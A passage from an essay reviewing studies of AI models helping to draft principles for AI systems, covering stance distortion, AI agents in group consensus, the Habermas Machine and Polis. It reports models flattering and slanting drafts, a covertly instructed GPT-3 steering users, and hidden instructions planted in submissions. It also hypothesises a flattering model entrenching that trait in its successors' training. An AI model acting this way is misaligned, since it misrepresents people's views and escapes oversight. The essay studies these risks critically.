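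On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the people behind the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. This suggests that models don't water everything down. When a model writes for one person, it seems to make the position firmer and the tone milder. Blandness more likely comes from the task of pleasing a whole group. For value-setting, the loss of anger could itself matter, since people often use "never" and "under no circumstances" to show which rules they regard as absolute.

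Averaged over 20 scales, the distortion was 10.5 points when the model knew only a person's rating, and about half that when it had the person's full paragraph. Organisers who want faithful drafts should therefore collect participants' written views as well as their votes.

Röttger and colleagues also tried to remove the exaggeration. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't work. Generating several versions and using specially trained models to pick the most faithful one cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, apparently because the faithful version also sounded less confident and less clear. A drafting system that selects for approval would tend to keep the exaggeration, because people like the text that comes with it.

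### When AI agents join the group

Models can also influence an outcome as members of a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 agree on how to describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, members described the shape, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The researchers varied how many members were AI agents.

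With three AI agents among the 24 members, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did, on terms that came mainly from the people. Agreement fell with eight or twelve agents and recovered with eighteen, but in that last group the people had adopted the agents' way of talking. Groups with few agents described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while groups with many listed triangles and squares. People in the mostly AI group had come to use its final description, but they agreed with it less than people in groups with few agents agreed with theirs.

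According to Chen and colleagues, the agents were influential because they began with descriptions much more alike than people's and changed them less. Eight agents made up a third of the group but supplied about 61% of the words that lasted, after adjustment for group size.

Of the experiments, this one is the least like drafting principles. A shape has no moral content, most of the agents came from a single model, and the mostly AI group contained only six people. A vote would also have let people reject the abstract wording if they disliked it. The result is more relevant to processes in which participants do the drafting. If many of them paste in sentences from a chatbot, a list officially written by the public could fill up with similar phrases from a few models, and people would then vote on statements whose similarity looks like independent agreement.

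### Principles that train the next drafter

If a model helps draft principles for AI, its leanings may affect the next model, which could then draft the next set of principles. Bhat and colleagues mention a more general form of this concern, that future models will probably learn from text people wrote with AI and so entrench the biases in it. Principles in a constitution affect the next model more directly, because developers use them to produce and score training material.

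A model that has learned to flatter because people rated flattering answers highly might draft a principle that an AI giving emotional support should be "warm, affirming and encouraging". People would approve it, since few would vote against warmth. The principle would then reward flattering answers in the next model's training, and that model would be even more likely to use such wording when it revises the principle.

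Whether this would get worse from round to round depends on the voters. If wording is scored from 0 (blunt) to 100 (reassuring), and the public prefers 50 but will accept anything within 10 points, a drafting model biased toward 80 can get 60 approved. If the public still prefers 50 in the next round, the limit stays at 60 and the drift stops, however biased the new model is. But if using a reassuring assistant has moved the public to 53, the limit rises to 63. The feedback is therefore most dangerous where using the models also changes people's opinions, or where the wording is so general that voters have no definite position to limit it.

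No experiment described above followed a principle from a model's draft into the training of the next model, so the feedback remains a hypothesis. It could occur, however, because models have already helped draft both Claude's constitution and changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, although employees made the final decisions.

Human drafters have leanings too, and developers' values already affect every model they train. But a thousand participants have different leanings, which partly cancel out, whereas the same leanings affect every sentence a single model writes. Using models from several companies may not help much. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, all three companies' models distorted people's opinions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure.

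### Is an organiser's influence easier to detect?

Organisers also steer the result, through the seed statements they write and the edits they make. In Collective Constitutional AI, this influence is fairly easy to find, but only because the researchers published the material. Anyone can read the 21 seeds in a few minutes, look for them in the finished constitution, and notice that "never" became "as possible". Participants can also see the seeds on the ballot, where they compete with statements from other participants.

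A model's influence is harder to see in a single case. Its statement reads smoothly, most people in the writing experiments thought slanted suggestions were balanced, and the model can't reliably explain why it chose one phrase over another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what a model writes, and proposes monitoring the mediating model with interpretability tools, which examine its internal workings.

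Over many cases, however, a model's habits are easier to measure than a person's, because organisers can repeat the model's work under different conditions. They can give it the same opinions a hundred times, which nobody could do with a human organiser, and see what it always leaves out. If seven people support a rule and three oppose it, they can swap the sides and check whether the new statement mirrors the old one. They can also withhold some opinions and see whether the draft changes. This advantage depends on somebody keeping the opinions, the instructions and all the drafts, including those that voters never saw.

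An organiser's influence through a model may be the hardest kind to detect. Jakesch and colleagues slanted GPT-3 with only a short instruction to explain why social media was good or bad, which their software inserted around participants' text without showing it to them. The model then suggested full sentences, 86% of which supported the intended side. If an organiser did this in a public consultation, the ballot would not reveal it, so publishing the model's instructions is at least as important as publishing the seeds.

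In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), an essay on how governments use AI to digest public comments, Beth Simone Noveck asks that people be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest how it represents them. Tracing a statement back to the opinions behind it would expose an added reason or a softened demand, but not an omission, because an omitted opinion has no statement to trace. To find omissions, somebody has to start with the opinions and look for each one in the result. Checking a random sample makes this practical. If checkers follow 100 randomly chosen answers and find all of them represented, they can be about 95% confident that less than 3% of all the answers are missing. In a consultation of a thousand people, the missing answers could still come from almost thirty people who share one view.

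## Is approving a text as good as having written it?

Even if a random check showed that a model's draft left out almost nothing participants said, the participants would still not have written it. Some critics think this matters however good the draft is, because people who only approve a text have given up part of what makes a decision their own.

### Texts that people approve without writing

Most people bound by a law had no part in drafting it. Voters in a referendum answer a question that officials wrote, and union members accept or reject a pay deal that negotiators wrote. Few people would call these votes worthless just because the voters didn't write the text.

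The Habermas Machine's developers defend it in similar terms. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, they write that they do not intend it to make binding policies on its own. Its statements are "proposals, subject to critique, refinement, and ultimately, approval or rejection" by the participants. They also define "common ground" fairly modestly, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but do not necessarily hold as deep beliefs. A statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion.

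That modesty is a problem when the text is used to train an AI system. Someone might accept "The AI should stay out of politics" so that the discussion can move on, without wanting a chatbot to follow that rule in every conversation. Organisers would have to ask separately whether people accept the statement and whether they want a chatbot to always follow it.

The comparison with laws also supports the critics in one respect. Citizens don't write laws, but they can vote out the legislators who do, and rival parties propose competing bills. Participants can't vote out a drafting model, and it usually has no competitor. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that people can hold officials to account for errors in summarising public comments, but can't do the same with a model.

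The right to refuse also matters little if refusing has no effect. The Habermas Machine's rankings always produce a winner, even when the group dislikes every statement. For approval to mean what it means in a union ballot, people need to be able to reject every draft, and the organisers need a plan for what to do if that happens.

### Help for people who find writing hard

A process that relies on participants' own sentences favours people who write well. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes how institutions' specialised language can exclude people twice, because they struggle to understand what an institution is asking and officials may disregard their replies for breaking the usual conventions. Researchers at iDem, an EU-funded project for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities, assessed documents from the European Parliament and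 the United Nations and found that 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying, depending on source and language.

iDem uses one model to mark what is difficult in a sentence and a larger one to rewrite it. In Sharoff's example, the original puts life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 at 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The simplified version tells readers how long babies born in those years were expected to live: 77 years for boys and 81 for girls. This is much easier to read, but it makes a slightly different claim. Statisticians normally calculate life expectancy by assuming that death rates will stay as they are, so the figure is not a forecast for those particular babies. The readers who most need the simpler sentence are also the least likely to notice the change.

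Sharoff also suggests that models could turn personal stories into the structured arguments that official forums prefer. This could help people officials would otherwise ignore, although models tend to make people sound less angry than they are. A participant can at least compare the rewritten story with what happened to them. It is harder for anyone to check a statement drafted from a thousand people's answers, so using a model to help people with their own contributions is easier to defend than using one to draft for the whole group.

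### What Habermas meant by agreement

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems in a machine that generates consensus. These problems concern the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the machine's implicit idea of rationality. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, which is roughly people's freedom to form their views by reasoning with one another.

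Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, cites a 2022 article in which Habermas described consensus as "unattainable", although the machine's name suggests that he expected deliberation to end in agreement. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion willing to reach agreement instead of trying to impose their position. They might not agree, and any conclusion they reached would have to remain open to challenge.

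Suppose two people argue about whether a chatbot should ever refuse a legal request. Each corrects a mistake in the other's reasoning, and they still disagree. On this view the discussion may have gone well, but measuring only how strongly they endorsed a joint statement would make it look like a failure.

The best reply is that a developer doesn't need to meet Habermas's standard. A company has to train its model on something even if people still disagree, and a widely acceptable text is arguably better than one its employees chose alone. The objection still identifies a weakness in the measure, because a high endorsement score doesn't show whether good arguments or smooth wording persuaded people.

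### The choices built into the machine

Palomo Hernández also finds political choices in the questions that groups discussed. DeepMind's researchers gave their question-writing model example questions, including one on horoscopes and one on whether to "further increase taxes for corporations". The word "further" may suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot. The researchers then removed questions they thought would provoke extremist or offensive comments, but did not publish how they decided. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda. But he concedes that the machine would also work on questions participants had chosen, so this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

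His criticism of the voting rule is partly out of date. He calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, which fits the 2022 version's averaged scores but not the 2024 version's rankings. The developers also note that organisers could change the rule to give minorities more weight. But he is right that no rule is neutral, since each one involves a judgement about how much a group should give up to satisfy its unhappiest member.

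A more basic complaint is that participants work alone, only writing opinions and judging statements. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, imagines people in separate pods, talking only to the machine. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM, he argues that this is not deliberation, because people come to understand one another's values through disagreements and emotional reactions. He also objects that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other.

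The developers concede in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that their procedure largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity. But they argue that people may be more honest in private, and that a process for thousands can include many affected people whom a small meeting would leave out. The second argument is fairly strong for AI systems, because their rules affect far more people than any assembly could hold.

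Zaghouani reports that two other critics, Oleart and Palomo Hernández, argue that technical fixes depoliticise decisions and bypass the organisations that stand between individuals and those in power. In his own article, Palomo Hernández adds that Google may benefit if the public comes to associate AI with less political conflict, because people who see less risk in AI will probably demand less regulation.

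A disability charity could argue for a principle on accessibility in one consultation after another and complain publicly if an AI company dropped it, while someone who once spent an hour on a survey probably wouldn't notice. But well-resourced groups can dominate an open consultation, which is a good reason to recruit individuals at random. Organisers could involve both, with individuals voting on the principles and organisations checking what the company does with the result.

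### What the losing side is owed

Lazar and Manuali judge uses of language models by six values that democratic institutions serve. The table applies these values to the narrower question of who words the statements. The assessment for value-setting processes in the last column is not from their article.

| Value | Meaning | Does it matter who drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has equal standing in the decision | Little, if all votes count equally and the ballot covers everyone's views |
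| Authorisation | People control those who act for them | Yes, if nobody answers for the draft |
| Participation | Taking part in political life is good in itself | Yes, since writing asks more of people than voting |
| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and losers have reason to accept the result | Yes, if losers can't see how the text came about |
| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with one another | Little; it depends on whether they talk |
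| Collective intelligence | Pooling knowledge leads to better decisions | Yes, if a drafter drops rare but valuable ideas |

Lazar and Manuali's main objection is about conciliation, or whether the losing side can accept the result. Someone who loses a majority vote can see why they lost. But when a model turns opinions into a statement, nobody can inspect the procedure, another run would probably give a different text, and the losing side can't be sure that no one tampered with the model. If the stakes were high, people would have an incentive to tamper with it, for example by hiding instructions in their submissions.

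This objection is strongest when the model's text is final. When participants vote on the drafts afterwards, anyone can count the votes, so the losers can see that they were outvoted. Only how those drafts reached the ballot remains unclear. People often don't know why a committee chose its wording either, though they can ask its members.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that approval in an experiment reveals much about real disputes. Participants in these studies resembled a jury, with little at stake and no party pressing them to hold firm. Lazar and Manuali expect people under real political pressure to sort a model's compromises by ideology and lose interest in them. They add that democratic politics probably doesn't lack proposals. That is plausible for taxes or immigration, but much less so for chatbots, because few people have settled views on them.

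They see "little harm" in using models to help the public design chatbots, because their six values matter much more when a decision involves the coercive power of the state. Users can switch to another chatbot, which they can't do with a government. But that judgment seems too relaxed for rules about how an assistant responds to someone who may be suicidal, or whether it will write political messages aimed at particular voters.

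### Polis and the idea of consensus

Even when participants write the statements, they mostly approve text that others wrote. If a different person wrote each of the 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI, nearly three-quarters of the participants still wrote none of them. The others wrote only a tiny part of what they voted on. Participants could submit statements, and the drafters were mostly people like them, but the public wrote the list only as a group, since most participants did not write any of it.

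Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that the developers of Polis have redefined consensus as a pattern that software finds in people's votes, rather than something people achieve by talking. Polis limits statements to 140 characters, doesn't allow replies, and groups people by their votes without considering what the statements mean.

Colin Megill, one of the developers, has given two reasons for not allowing replies. In a 2022 interview he said most people on social media read and never write, so a simple vote lets everyone take part with little effort. In a 2016 blog post he wrote that without replies the results form a table, which machines are very good at analysing. The reasons are compatible, but only the first is about what participants need.

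Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, stopped using Polis after one experiment. He told Connor that the statements Polis identified had "no substantive connections" with one another, so he didn't think the word "consensus" applied. Connor found no other public criticism like his. She also relied on developers' talks, papers and press coverage instead of interviewing participants, so her work doesn't show how users generally feel about Polis.

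Unconnected points of agreement are less of a problem for a constitution than for a city that must choose one plan. If both opinion groups approve a principle on honesty and another on accessibility, developers can include both. Separate votes leave conflicts between approved principles unresolved. A drafter writing the whole document could resolve them, but voters would then need to see how the conflicts were resolved.

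Polis may come to include statements written by a model. The Computational Democracy Project, which created Polis, insists that language models should not replace participants. But it has experimented with having Claude summarise comments from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then write new comments that were likely to win consensus. The developers imagined people voting on these as they do on human-written comments, partly to check whether the summaries were right. This is a sensible way to catch errors, provided voters know which comments came from a model.

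### Sentences without reasons

If deliberation means exchanging reasons with other people, as Palomo Hernández and many political theorists hold, neither design qualifies, because participants never answer one another. But the Habermas Machine comes closer than Polis, because people explain their opinions, read a statement that contains reasons and then criticise it. On Polis, a person can take part without giving or reading any reasons. This is a problem for anyone who values deliberation and therefore wants participants to write the statements.

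Not knowing voters' reasons can also cause practical problems later. Suppose everyone approves "The AI should not diagnose illnesses". Half think AI makes too many mistakes, and the other half think patients should hear bad news from a human. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors, the first half may want to drop the rule, but the second half will not. The developer can't tell from the original vote whether people still want the rule. Organisers could avoid this by asking voters for a short reason, whoever drafted the statement.

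### Would people take part?

The survey of 1,850 people in Germany in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* found them less willing to join discussions run by AI. According to Sharoff, respondents assessed AI's usefulness in six of twelve deliberation tasks, and those sceptical of AI were especially reluctant to take part. The result shows their reaction to the idea of AI-run discussions, since they did not judge anything an AI had produced.

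People who have been through such a process are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes surveys in which Habermas Machine participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. It also cites a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures. That study is less relevant to drafting, because its participants talked to each other and the software only managed the conversation. In both cases, people who refuse to deal with AI may have stayed away, which can make support for a result look higher than it is. The surplus of AI enthusiasts in the 2023 trial on medical advice probably had the same effect.

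### Acceptance and legitimacy

People can accept or reject a process without good reason. They may distrust a careful process because it involves AI, or approve a poor draft because they assume a machine is neutral. Sætra shares Cohen and Kugelberg's worry about this apparent neutrality, and calls for research into whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a machine wrote them.

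According to Zaghouani, a common theme in critiques of the Habermas Machine is that endorsement is not enough. People must also be able to trace, contest and change how a process represents their contributions. By that standard, OpenAI's work on the Model Spec did worse than either design, because participants never saw the changes that researchers and models proposed based on their answers.

Zaghouani proposes choosing drafts with a broader score:

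score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a draft reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it omits important criticisms. The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. In an invented example, each weight is 0.25:

| Draft | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
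| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

This system chooses B, whereas one that considered only endorsement would choose A. Each draft would also need a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times per round, with extra challenges for people from underrepresented groups. They would have the final say and could veto the result.

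Zaghouani has yet to test the proposed design with participants. The software would judge whether a draft reflects an opinion by measuring how similar the two texts are, and such measures can rate "should" and "should not" as nearly the same. The weights are also a political choice, so Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for them before the process begins. Those representatives would then decide how much less popular a draft may be in order to include a minority's criticism, a choice that most participants in the processes described so far never had.
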